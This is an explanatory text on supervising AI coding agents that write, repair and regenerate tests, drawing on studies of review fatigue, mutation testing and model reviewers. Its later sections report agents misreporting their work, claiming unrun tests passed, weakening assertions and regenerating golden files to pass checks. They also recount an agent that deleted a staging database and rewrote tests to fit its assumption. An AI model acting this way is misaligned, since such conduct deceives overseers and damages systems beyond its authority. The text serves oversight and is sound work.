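Checking less is a reasonable decision if checks cost more than they save. Whether they do depends on four quantities, which the following example fills with invented numbers. Suppose 5% of an agent's tests are faulty, an inspection catches 60% of the faulty ones, a missed fault costs the company ten hours of work later, and an inspection takes 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. On average, an inspection then saves

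0.05 × 0.6 × 10 hours = 0.3 hours,

which is more than the 0.2 hours it takes. The table changes one number at a time.

| Invented situation | Saved per inspection | Spent per inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tests are faulty | 0.30 hours | 0.2 hours | Checking pays. |
| 2% of tests are faulty | 0.12 hours | 0.2 hours | Checking costs more than it saves. |
| 5% are faulty, but a tired reviewer catches only 30% | 0.15 hours | 0.2 hours | Checking costs more than it saves. |
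| 5% are faulty, and the reviewer bears a tenth of the loss | 0.03 hours for the reviewer | 0.2 hours | Checking pays for the company but not for the reviewer. |

With these numbers, inspection breaks even when 3.3% of the tests are faulty. If an agent's fault rate falls from 5% to 2%, it is therefore rational for a team to stop inspecting every test, and doing so isn't overreliance. This holds only for faults that take up about ten hours. If a wrong refund test could take up a hundred hours, inspecting it would be worthwhile even at a 1% fault rate, since it would save 0.6 hours on average.

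The bottom row shows a problem that better habits won't solve. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on a test loses that time today, while a missed fault mostly hurts whoever debugs the refund system next spring. A third of the tests would have to be faulty for this reviewer to gain from checking. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. A manager who wants tests checked should count review as part of the work, instead of expecting people to fit it in between tasks they get credit for.

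The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows what share of tests is faulty. In practice, reviewers judge this from experience, and a run of tests that look fine is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose a reviewer inspects 20 tests and notices nothing wrong. If 5% of tests are faulty and inspection catches 60% of those, this happens 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). If only 2% are faulty, it happens 79% of the time. The run therefore does little to show whether the fault rate is 5%, where checking is worthwhile, or 2%, where it isn't. A run of 100 tests without a noticed fault would be stronger evidence, because it would happen 5% of the time at the higher fault rate and 30% of the time at the lower one.

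A count of tests in which the reviewer found no faults is evidence that the agent is reliable only if the reviewer really inspected them. Someone who skims will find no faults, because a test with a missed fault looks the same to them as a correct one. They will then trust the agent more and skim more. The count also has to restart when the model is updated or the work moves to another module, because the earlier tests are weak evidence about the new ones.

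### Rotation, size limits, audits and sampling

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's work. They didn't test this, but their data give it some support. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points). If the change lies more in the reviewer than in the agent, rotating reviewers should help more than switching agents. However, these results rest on small numbers, and the study can't show that people caught more faults when they were new to the work.

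Rotating reviewers also has a drawback. An engineer who has reviewed refund tests for six months may be habituated, but may also be the only one who remembers why split refunds matter. A newcomer brings fresh attention but has never seen the rule, and so checks the 500-euro test against the code. Rotation therefore makes most sense among people who know the requirement, or with a written table of expected results that newcomers can use. One person should still own the suite, because otherwise responsibility is divided among so many people that nobody has a reason to check.

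Limits on the size of a pull request are more popular. In the survey, 51.0% of respondents said they tend to defer or skip a very large AI-authored change that nobody has broken into clear parts, and some ask for smaller changes in stages. The invented numbers illustrate why smaller pull requests could help. If a reviewer catches 60% of the faults among the first dozen tests and 30% among the last, inspecting the last ones is no longer worth the time. Nobody has measured where this drop begins for generated tests, so a limit of twelve or twenty tests is a guess that a team should adjust.

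An agent can easily meet a limit on pull request size without reducing the reviewer's work, for example by splitting sixty refund tests across five pull requests. A reviewer who sees the tests in pieces may also find it harder to notice that none of them contains a split refund. It's better to limit the number of tests per goal. The engineer can ask the agent to submit only tests that could reveal something the others can't, and to group them by the part of the rule they check. Limiting how many tests one person reviews in a day addresses fatigue more directly than any limit on a single pull request.

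The habituation paper also suggests auditing approval streaks, with a second look whenever one reviewer approves many tests in a row. A streak alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If 5% of tests are faulty and a reviewer never makes a mistake, 20 approvals in a row will still occur 36% of the time. An audit that flags every such run will mostly flag careful reviewers working with a good agent. Reviewers can also end a streak by asking for a trivial change, such as a different test name. The second look is more useful than the streak count. If a colleague re-examines a few randomly chosen approved tests without seeing the original verdict, the team learns more about both the reviewer and the agent. Planting known faults among the tests would measure the reviewer's catch rate more directly.

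Risk-based sampling changes which tests people inspect. In the theory of Agarwal and colleagues, requiring human approval only for important changes shortens the wait, while requiring it for every change lengthens it. The theory does not predict how many faults selective approval lets through. Suppose an agent submits 100 tests, 20 of which depend on the refund rule. With invented fault rates of 15% for those tests and 2.5% for the other 80, five tests are again faulty. The other numbers stay the same.

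| What the team inspects | Hours spent | Hours saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tests | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Only the 20 refund tests | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| Only the 80 other tests | 16 | 12 | −4 |

Inspecting only the refund tests gives the best result and takes a fifth of the time. The real advantage is probably larger, because a wrong refund test tends to do more damage than a wrong date format test, and because a reviewer with 20 tests can properly predict each result instead of skimming 100 tests.

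This depends on sorting the tests correctly. The survey shows that many reviewers regard added tests as routine, so a policy that sorts by file type would put every test in the low-risk group. The team should instead sort tests by the consequences of a wrong expected result. An engineer who knows the rules should do the sorting, since an agent without information about the refund rule can't identify which tests depend on it.

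The team should still inspect a few of the other tests at random. Checking 8 of the 80 takes 1.6 hours and saves only 1.2 on average, but it gives the team a chance to notice if the fault rate in that group rises. Otherwise, nobody would discover the rise until the faults caused trouble. Eight tests are too few to estimate a rate of 2.5%, so the team has to add up the results over several months and start again when the agent changes.

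## Checking that the suite can catch faults

Inspecting a sample of tests shows whether those tests are right, but the suite may still miss a fault. Teams often judge a suite by its coverage and mutation score, which a tool can compute without anyone reading a test. An agent can raise both without finding the fault in the refund function.

### What coverage leaves out

Suppose an agent tests the refund function at 100 euros, expecting no approval, and at 900 euros, expecting approval. Both tests pass. The condition `amount > 500` is false at 100 and true at 900, so the tests execute every line and both branches. The report shows full coverage, but a refund of exactly 500 euros still goes out without a manager's approval.

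Coverage records which code ran. It doesn't show which other values could have taken the same path or whether any test checked the result. If someone deleted both assertions, coverage would stay at 100%.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) found many lines that no test ran in code written by agents. They collected 4,882 pull requests by coding agents in Java and Python projects. Of those that changed program code, 49.6% also changed tests. They measured how many of the new lines were run by any test in the merged pull requests whose projects they could build.

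| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| New lines that the project's existing tests executed | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests with test changes in which the agent's tests raised coverage of the new lines | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| New lines in error-handling blocks that no test executed | 86.0% | 81.0% |

Some of the Java pull requests could not gain coverage because existing tests already covered every new line. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain added new tests, but those tests ran other code. The Java figure for error handling is based on only 43 lines, compared with 1,356 for Python. In the shop, an error-handling block might decide whether a 600-euro refund is paid when the approval service is down, and if no test runs that block, nobody knows what it will do.

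AI wrote 16.4% of the 2,232 commits that added tests in the ten TypeScript projects that Yoshimoto and colleagues studied. Its share ranged from 1.9% in a large Microsoft project to 100% in a project with five contributors. The median AI-written test had two assertions, compared with one in the median human-written test. More assertions don't necessarily check more, since two assertions can check the same result.

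The researchers could measure coverage in three of the projects. Commits with AI-written tests raised branch coverage by an average of 0.01 to 0.18 percentage points, depending on the project. After human commits, the average change ranged from a loss of 0.14 points to a gain of 0.21. In a program with 10,000 branches, 0.18 points is 18 branches. The researchers call the AI's contribution comparable to that of human developers, but only 59 of the 531 commits were the AI's. They also did not measure whether the tests found faults.

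### A mutation test by hand

In mutation testing, a tool runs the suite on slightly changed versions of the program. Testers call each version a mutant and say a test kills a mutant if the test fails when run on it. The table shows four mutants of the refund function, each with a replacement for `amount > 500`.

| Replacement | Test at 100 euros | Test at 900 euros | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount >= 500` | passes | passes | survives |
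| `amount < 500` | fails | fails | killed |
| always true | fails | passes | killed |
| always false | passes | fails | killed |

The two tests kill three of the four mutants, a mutation score of 75%. The surviving mutant is the most useful part of the result because it shows that neither test distinguishes "more than 500" from "500 or more". An engineer who looks up which rule the shop wants will find the fault.

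An agent told to raise the mutation score may never look up the correct result for 500 euros. It can run the function with that amount, copy the answer and add a test that expects no approval. This test passes on the current program and fails on the first mutant, so the score rises to 100%. But that mutant is the correct program, so the suite will now fail if anyone fixes the fault.

The correct test, which expects approval at 500 euros, would not improve the mutation score. Mutation testing starts from a suite that passes on the unchanged program, because otherwise nobody could tell which failures the mutants caused. This test already fails on the unchanged program, so the team has to leave it out before computing a score.

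A high mutation score shows that the tests react to small changes in the existing code. Their expected results can still be wrong, and the score doesn't reflect missing code. For example, no small change to `needs_approval` will make it add up two refunds of 300 euros or make the bulk-refund page call it. A score below 100% doesn't always mean that a test is missing. If the shop pays only whole cents, `amount >= 500.01` behaves exactly like `amount > 500`, so no test can kill that mutant, which testers call an equivalent mutant.

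### Whether the scores track real bugs

A flawed measure can still be useful if suites with higher scores tend to find more bugs. Earlier studies of mostly human-written tests cast doubt on this. Inozemtseva and Holmes studied coverage, and Papadakis and colleagues studied mutation scores. Both studies found that much of the apparent relationship came from suite size, since larger suites have higher scores and also find more bugs.

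In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated these analyses with about 101,000 tests written by 11 language models. As in their study of misleading code, the models wrote tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, working from either the faulty or the corrected version. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the share of bugs detected, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

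| Suites compared | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, tests written from correct code | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same model, tests written from correct code | mostly below 0.2 | below 0.4 |
| Tests written from faulty code | below 0.4 | not applicable |

The top row rests on only 13 data points, one for each model and setting, but it suggests that models' average scores are of some use in choosing between them for regression testing. Suite size doesn't explain this result, because the correlations stayed at 0.86 and 0.83 when every suite had ten tests. Models that wrote more tests did not reliably kill more mutants.

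Most teams, by contrast, have already chosen an agent and want to know whether today's suite is good. The middle row suggests that the scores are little help in judging that. The evidence is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues compared random groups of 100 methods, with one suite per method from each model, rather than a better and a worse suite for the same method. Some methods may have bugs that are harder to find.

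The bottom row applies to the refund function, whose code already contains the fault. Coverage of faulty code barely predicted whether the tests would expose the fault. The researchers did not compute mutation scores in this setting because doing so requires a passing suite, which would have excluded the tests that expose the bug.

### Comparisons with human testers

Counting the bugs that tests detect avoids these proxies, but the count depends on what the testers knew. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used 29 bugs from the history of open-source Python projects. Tests written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of them (69.0%), while the projects' human-written tests detected 5 (17.2%).

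The model's prompt could include the bug description and the patch that fixed the bug, whereas people had written their tests before the bug was known or without regard to it. In the refund case, this would be like asking an agent for a test after telling it that a developer changed `>` to `>=` because 500-euro refunds had skipped approval. The choice of bugs probably also put the human tests at a disadvantage, because a bug that existing tests catch early is less likely to enter such a collection. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge the difference in information and say that a fair comparison would give human testers the same context.

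The two sets of tests had similar line coverage, 84.8% for the human tests and 88.5% for the model's. The paper presents this as proof that coverage is a poor guide to fault detection. However, the coverage figures are averages over 52 tasks, and the 29 bugs are only part of that set, so the comparison between coverage and fault detection is less exact than it appears.

The study better supports a narrower practice, in which an agent writes a test for a bug after a team has confirmed the bug and has a fix under review. A tool can then check that the test fails on the old version and passes on the new one. This check is strong because a person has already decided that the new behaviour is right. It is worth running because the model missed 9 of the 29 bugs even when it had the patch.

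An experiment by Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025), *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, came closer to ordinary testing, in which nobody knows the bugs beforehand. Students had 60 minutes to find defects in a Java library with 37 planted faults. The researchers compared 30 students who used ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot or similar tools with 48 people who had done the same task by hand for a study published in 2012.

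| Average per participant | With LLM support | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Branch coverage | 26% | 16% |
| Defects found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| False alarms (tests that fail on correct code) | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The students with LLM support found more defects mainly because they wrote more tests. They found about 11 defects per 100 tests, compared with 14 for students who worked by hand. False alarms made up a similar share of tests in both groups (8.6% and 10.0%), but the LLM group had more of them to investigate. The researchers identified false alarms by running every test on a fault-free version of the library. A working team has no such version, so it would have to compare each failure with the documentation.

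One student wrote 31 tests but reached zero coverage because they had tested similar classes in Java's standard library by mistake. A coverage report would have shown this at once.

More than a decade separates the two groups, and students could withdraw their results, which may have removed some of the weakest results. The library also resembled Java's collection classes, which language models know well. But the participants had only the documentation and the compiled program, not the source code, so they could not copy an expected result from a faulty line. Part of the benefit may therefore depend on conditions that an agent working inside a project doesn't have.

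### Meta's tests against chosen faults

Ordinary mutation tools make the same mechanical changes everywhere. Meta has instead used a language model to invent faults of a particular kind and write tests that catch them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, ACH, and its use for privacy.

ACH starts from a description of a concern, such as an earlier privacy bug. The model adds a similar bug to a copy of an existing class. If this faulty version passes all existing tests, they would miss the bug. ACH uses a second prompt to have the model check whether the change affects what the program does, to weed out equivalent mutants. In some of those, the model had only inserted a comment announcing a bug. ACH uses a third prompt to generate a test that should pass on the original class and fail on the faulty one, and runs the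 test to confirm this before showing it to an engineer.

Meta's ACH produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, but each caught an invented fault (a mutant) that no existing test caught. A filter based on coverage would have discarded these tests, almost half the total. An earlier Meta tool built to increase coverage caught only 2.4% of the mutants, compared with 15% for ACH.

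In December 2024, engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. They rated 36% as possibly or definitely related to privacy. They often accepted the others because those tests covered nontrivial code or an awkward special case. Foster and colleagues see this as a side benefit, and it may be one, but a manager who counted every accepted test as a privacy test would greatly overestimate how well the suite protects privacy.

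The acceptance rate also depends on the reviewers. WhatsApp's engineers accepted 56% of the tests and Messenger's accepted 90%, although the WhatsApp engineers rated theirs at least as relevant to privacy. The researchers suspect that the teams' cultures differ. Acceptance shows that engineers thought a test was worth keeping, which is weaker evidence than a real fault that the test later caught.

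ACH's prompt calls the existing class the "original correct class". This assumption suits ACH's purpose of protecting working code against future mistakes. If the code is already wrong, the same procedure can produce tests that preserve the mistake. For the refund function, the model might propose `>=` as the fault, then write a test that expects no approval at 500 euros. The test would meet all of ACH's guarantees, since it builds, passes reliably and catches a "fault" that no existing test caught.

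Meta's later paper, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), distinguishes hardening tests, which pass now and guard against later changes, from catching tests, which are meant to fail on a proposed change before it enters the product. When a catching test fails, either the change or the test may be wrong. In one of the paper's false positives, a test reports a fix as a new failure. The copied test at 500 euros would do the same if someone corrected the comparison.

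Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, report on 22,126 generated tests. Methods that took the proposed change into account produced four times as many candidate catches as hardening tests did. Rules and language models then sorted the failures, so people had 70% fewer to review.

### Mechanical checks instead of reading

Meta's results support a broader proposal that engineers should read fewer tests and have tools check them instead. People become less attentive during a long review, while a tool checks every test the same way. Tools can also easily detect some defects that reviewers find hard to see. For example, a tool can look for tests that cannot fail by replacing the function's result with different constants and identifying the tests that pass with every constant it tries.

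Tools can reduce repetition too. If fifty refund tests differ only in the amount and all kill the same mutants, the engineer may need to read only one. But a useful test can look like a duplicate if no mutant covers the behavior it checks. A test at 499.996 euros is meant to check how the payment system rounds, but a tool would mark it as a duplicate of a test at 100 euros because both kill the same mutants.

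The proposal fails if the team removes people entirely. The table shows the results of the usual automatic checks on the two possible tests at 500 euros, assuming the suite already contains the tests at 100 and 900.

| Check | Wrong test (expects no approval) | Right test (expects approval) |
|---|---|---|
| Builds and runs | yes | yes |
| Gives the same result every time | yes | yes |
| Passes on the current code | yes | no |
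| Adds coverage | no | no |
| Kills a mutant that no other test kills | yes | no score, because it already fails |

An automatic filter based on these checks would keep the wrong test and discard the right one. Liang and colleagues explain that such results are easy to misread because raising coverage, agreeing with a reference program and detecting a broken requirement are different kinds of evidence. Here the reference program is the faulty refund function, so agreement with it doesn't show that a test follows the refund rule.

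Someone therefore has to supply the intended behaviour, but this need not mean reading every test. An engineer can write the rule once and have the computer apply it to many cases:

```
def test_refund_rule():
    for cents in range(0, 100001):
        assert needs_approval(cents / 100) == (cents >= 50000)
```

This test checks every amount from zero to 1,000 euros and fails at exactly 500. The engineer only has to check the condition `cents >= 50000` against the written rule. If an agent derived that condition from the code, it would write `cents > 50000`, and all 100,001 comparisons would pass.

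For the many requirements that are harder to put into one line, the engineer can keep a table of expected results and have a tool compare the agent's assertions with it. The tool can report every assertion that contradicts the table and every case in the table that has no test. It can't report a case that nobody entered, such as the split refund, so the engineer still has to decide what belongs in the table.

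### A second model as reviewer

Having another model review the agent's tests is cheaper than asking a colleague, but it adds little unless that model has different information or weaknesses from the agent. If both models are given only the condition `amount > 500`, both may accept a test that expects no approval at 500 euros, even if the requirement is that approval starts at 500.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude models as reviewers of code changes, not of tests. They used 90 agent-written patches for the Python web framework Django. All the patches had passed the original tests of a well-known benchmark, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to a stronger set of tests, with some labels corrected by hand.

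The reviewers had the text of the reported issue and the project's code, and could write and run their own tests, but they did not see the official fix. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, from low to high effort | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 2, 2, 2 |
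| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 2, 7, 4 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Such a review can still be worth its average price of 12 cents or less. If a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, accepting only those that Opus approves at high effort would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from about 83% to about 91%.

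The true error rate may be lower than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, Claude Opus 5.5, itself one of the three models under test, later judged that the issue did not require the behaviour that the stronger test checked. Accepting such a patch may be the right decision. Without those 32, the sample was too small to confirm that more effort helped. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review, though the finding that no setting was a strong safeguard does little to promote that software.

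The same data give a rough indication of whether a second reviewer would catch what the first missed. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. Both rejected the same 22, so Haiku added five catches, and 21 wrong patches got past both models. If their misses had been unrelated, only about 13 would have. The models may share blind spots because they come from the same company. They may also have missed the same patches because some faults are hard for any reviewer to find, or because some patches were counted as wrong only because a test was too strict. The study does not show how much a model from another company would add.

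A second model reviewing the tests should receive the requirement and the proposed test in a fresh session, without the first agent's explanation and preferably without the code. Its answer is easier to check if it is asked to quote the sentence in the requirement that supports each expected result. If the requirement is wrong or omits a case, a second model will not correct that.

Rejections are more useful than acceptances in this arrangement. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a reproduction that an engineer can run, such as an input with its result. An acceptance offers less to verify, and an engineer who reads only the verdict can miss a defect that the model found. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the tested defect in their comments.

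## Supervising an agent that runs and rewrites tests

Suppose the shop has fixed its refund function and now has a good test suite, including a test that a refund of exactly 500 euros waits for approval. An agent runs the suite every night, repairs tests that fail and writes new ones when the code changes. An engineer who checked the suite on Monday can't be sure what it tests on Friday, because the agent may have edited it four times since. The engineer learns about most of those edits from the agent's reports, if at all.

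Five decisions can pass to the agent in this arrangement. Each corresponds to one of the modes of overreliance in Enoiu's list.

| What the agent does | Decision the engineer gives up | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a run (execution) | Which results deserve attention | The report says "no failures", but the run skipped three tests. |
| Repairs a failing test (maintenance) | Whether the test or the code is wrong | The test passes again with a weaker assertion. |
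| Regenerates a suite (regeneration) | Which test goals the suite must keep | Nobody can find the test for split refunds. |
| Hands a subtask to another agent (delegation) | How much evidence is enough | The report calls the subtask complete, but the log covers only part of it. |
| Decides when to ask for help (escalation) | Which doubts need a person | The agent has worked through many unclear requirements without a question. |

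### Summaries of test runs

Agents often claim more than their records support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports. The sessions covered coding in general. A claim counted as unsupported if it went beyond the evidence, even if it was true.

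The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check. In one case, an agent used a stand-in for the real application to test whether a plugin would start. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

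Outright false claims about tests seem to be less common. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 14 agent configurations six small tasks, three times each, and compared their final messages with their command logs. The study counted runs in which the agent claimed passing tests without running any, hid a destructive command or said almost nothing about its edits. Most configurations never did any of these, but Gemini CLI did in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two. A supervisor should therefore worry more about what the agent concludes from the tests than about whether it ran them.

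Claims of success also deserve more suspicion than admissions of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to check claims of completion first when time is short.

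For the refund suite, the engineer can require every summary to begin with the test runner's counts, such as "40 tests: 37 passed, 0 failed, 3 skipped". A script can copy these from the log so that the agent can't leave out the skipped tests.

### Repairs to failing tests

In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, Zilberfeld (2026) reports finding the line "The test was wrong. Rewriting." seven times in the log of a single build. The test or the code may be wrong, he writes, but it is also possible that the test never runs the code it is meant to check. One of his tests was supposed to recreate a timing fault between two operations, but the operations never overlapped. He admits that he rarely reads the logs when the tests pass, and calls this a bet rather than trust.

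A weakened test can be hard to spot because the repair may be small. Suppose an agent replaces the first of these lines with the second:

```
assert refund.status == "waiting for approval"
assert refund.status is not None
```

The new assertion passes for any status, including "paid".

A correct repair can also defeat a test's purpose. Suppose the shop lowers its limit from 500 to 400 euros, and the suite has tests at 499, 500 and 501. The test at 499 fails because it expects no approval, and the agent correctly changes it to expect approval. The agent leaves the other two alone because they still pass. All three amounts are now well above the limit, so if the programmer repeats the old mistake and writes `amount > 400` instead of `amount >= 400`, no test will catch it.

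In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents handle such cases. They took 314 code changes from ten Java projects, removed the developers' changes to the tests, asked agents to update the tests, and compared which tests the agents and the developers had changed. The agents' average F1 score was about 60% for tests that failed after the code change, and about 36% for tests that still passed but no longer checked the new behaviour properly. One test in the second group removed line breaks before comparing two texts, so a change in formatting could never make it fail.

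The agents mostly ran the suite, fixed what failed and ran it again, so they had no reason to look at passing tests. Newer models may do better, since the study used models from early 2026 or before, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents were told that the code was up to date and the tests might be outdated, so the results don't show whether agents can distinguish a wrong test from wrong code.

### Regenerated suites

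An agent can also replace expected results in bulk. Some projects store the output a program should produce in "golden files". To regenerate one, the agent runs the current program and saves whatever it outputs. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, found that 85% of the test files Codex touched already existed. Most of these were regenerated golden files in a single project, so the figure is weak evidence about other projects.

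Regenerating a golden file is fine if someone intended the output to change. But a performance fix usually shouldn't change the output, so a mismatch with the golden file may be the only sign that the fix broke something. If the agent regenerates the file in the same step, the test will no longer show the mismatch.

When an agent rewrites a whole suite, an engineer can compare the test goals before and after. This takes a few minutes if the team keeps a list of its goals, and it can reveal that a test, such as one for split refunds, is gone. Running both suites against the same mutants can show whether the new one misses faults that the old one caught.

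### What happens to old tests in real projects

Milanese and colleagues' comparison of Java pull requests is the best evidence so far on how agents treat existing tests. It covers 18,375 pull requests with agent involvement and 95,759 with none detectable, from 391 projects that each had at least ten of both kinds. Most of the projects were small and young, with a median of three contributors.

The researchers compared pull requests within each project because the overall totals are misleading. Across all projects, the two groups changed test code almost equally often (60.1% and 59.4%), but developers used agents more in projects where pull requests changed tests less often, which hid a difference between the groups. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that gives each project its own baseline and its own gap between the groups, and adjusts for the size of the change.

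The table shows how many percentage points more or less often agent-supported pull requests made each kind of change in a typical project.

| | Only tests changed | Tests linked to code changed in the same pull request | Other tests in pull requests that also changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a test | +6.6 | +8.8 | +10.4 |
| Modified a test | −6.5 | −4.7 | −7.9 |
| Deleted a test | −3.5 | −0.9 | −2.5 |

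All nine differences were statistically significant. In the middle column, for example, 21.7% of agent-supported pull requests modified an existing test, compared with 26.4% of other pull requests. The gaps varied a lot between projects, and in about a quarter to a third of the projects, agent-supported pull requests modified tests more often.

This fits the benchmark result that agents overlook outdated tests that still pass. It could also mean that developers give agents tasks that call for new tests. The data include only merged pull requests, so they show what projects accepted after review, not what the agents first produced. Milanese and colleagues warn that obsolete tests may accumulate and that developers may have to do more of the maintenance, but they would need to follow projects over time to confirm this.

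Agent-supported pull requests added assertions to the tests they modified more often than other pull requests did (23.5% against 19.6%), and the study found no difference in how often the two groups removed assertions. A modified test lost all its own checks in 0.79% of cases with agent involvement and 0.49% without. These losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless because the check was moved into a helper function. These results don't support the fear that agents routinely strip tests of their checks. However, the study counted an edited assertion as one removal and one addition, so it cannot show whether a change from `True` to `False` was right.

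The researchers suggest two quick checks for reviewers. The first is whether a modified test still contains an assertion. Reviewers should also read the assertion, because one as weak as `refund.status is not None` would pass this check. The second, for pull requests that only add tests, is which part of the class the new tests exercise. In these pull requests, agent-supported tests covered 44.5% of the lines in the classes they ran, compared with 55.6% for other tests. This result is tentative because only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups. The researchers also advise teams to ask agents explicitly to review and update existing tests linked to the code they change.

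### Three agents and a changed requirement

Delegation adds another layer of reports. Enoiu illustrates this with an invented industrial control system whose requirements have just changed. Agent A detects the change, regenerates the boundary tests, and has agent B check how the system's inputs interact. Agent B reports no failures, but its evidence covers only single interaction cases. Agent C flags that an important interaction remains untested, but the final summary omits this.

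A supervisor could have stepped in at five points:

| Moment | What the supervisor could have done |
|---|---|
| A regenerates the boundary tests | Compare the old test goals with the new ones |
| A hands the interaction checks to B | State which combinations of inputs B must test |
| B reports no failures | Ask for the list of combinations B ran |
| C flags the untested interaction | Make sure the warning reaches a person |
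| The summary appears | Check whether it lists every open warning |

B's report may be accurate, since nothing failed in the cases it ran, but that doesn't show that the interactions have no faults. Anyone who reads only A's summary of the report is even less likely to notice the difference.

The fourth point is probably the easiest place to intervene, because agent C has already found the problem. In Enoiu's framework, agents can share information without committing anyone to act on it, and C's warning could easily be shared that way. A team could instead block the status "complete" until a person has closed every open warning. The drawback is false alarms. If C raises thirty a day, people will soon close warnings unread. Intervening at the second point takes more thought beforehand, but it also works without agent C.

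### When the agent does not ask

In Computer Weekly's *As agentic code accelerates software delivery, developers risk becoming the bottleneck*, Dave Colwell, a vice president at the testing company Tricentis, describes an agent that should have asked for help. A Tricentis developer asked the agent to build a feature, and it found the database connection was missing. It assumed the developer wanted a solution without a database, so it rewrote the back end, deleted the database from the staging environment (a copy of the system for final checks), and changed the deployment process to propagate the deletion. It also updated the tests so that they passed without the database.

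The developer reviewed the visible result and the tests passed, but an infrastructure health check in staging eventually caught the problem. Asking one question about the missing connection would have prevented it.

This is the company's own account, and nobody outside has confirmed the details. Tricentis also sells AI testing tools, and they fit the remedy Colwell describes, in which one group of agents builds and a separate group tries to break the result. Even so, the story shows why the passing tests meant nothing. The agent had changed them to fit its assumption, while the health check still expected a database.

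Agents differ in how readily they object. In Parikh's experiment, a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along silently in all six of its replies, while Claude Code never did in six. An overnight run without objections may therefore mean that nothing was unclear, or only that the product rarely objects. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which most visible resolutions of misunderstandings required the user to correct the agent.

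Teams can reduce the need for judgement by listing when the agent must stop. For the refund suite, the list could include a missing service, a requirement with two possible readings, and any repair that would change an expected result. An engineer can test the rule by planting an ambiguous requirement and checking whether the agent stops to ask about it.

### Why occasional supervision is harder than it looks

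Engineers who let an agent work and check on it only now and then can find it hard to step in. Enoiu cites two classic works on automation to explain why. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operators the rest, including taking over when something unusual happens. But taking over requires practice and current knowledge, which operators lose when the machine does the routine work. They also have to monitor a system that the company installed because it was supposed to do the job better than they could.

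The same can happen to the engineer responsible for the refund suite. For two months, the agent handles routine failures caused by renamed buttons and changed file paths. Then a test of split refunds fails for a reason the agent can't resolve, and the engineer has to take over. Because the agent has made all the easy repairs, the engineer hasn't read the suite since spring and has to work out what the test is for before deciding whether it is right.

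Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to decide how much to hand over. They distinguish four functions that a system can take on: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation on a scale from 1 to 10. The upper half of the scale, applied to a failing test, looks like this:

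| Level | What happens when a test fails |
|---|---|
| 5 | The agent proposes a repair and makes it if the engineer approves. |
| 6 | The engineer has a limited time to veto the repair. |
| 7 | The agent makes the repair and then always informs the engineer. |
| 8 | It informs the engineer only if asked. |
| 9 | It informs the engineer only if it decides to. |
| 10 | It decides everything and ignores the engineer. |

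An agent that chooses which repairs to mention in its morning summary works at level 9, though the team may believe it works at level 7 because a summary arrives every day. The team can correct this with a script that lists every changed test, including those the agent leaves out of its summary.

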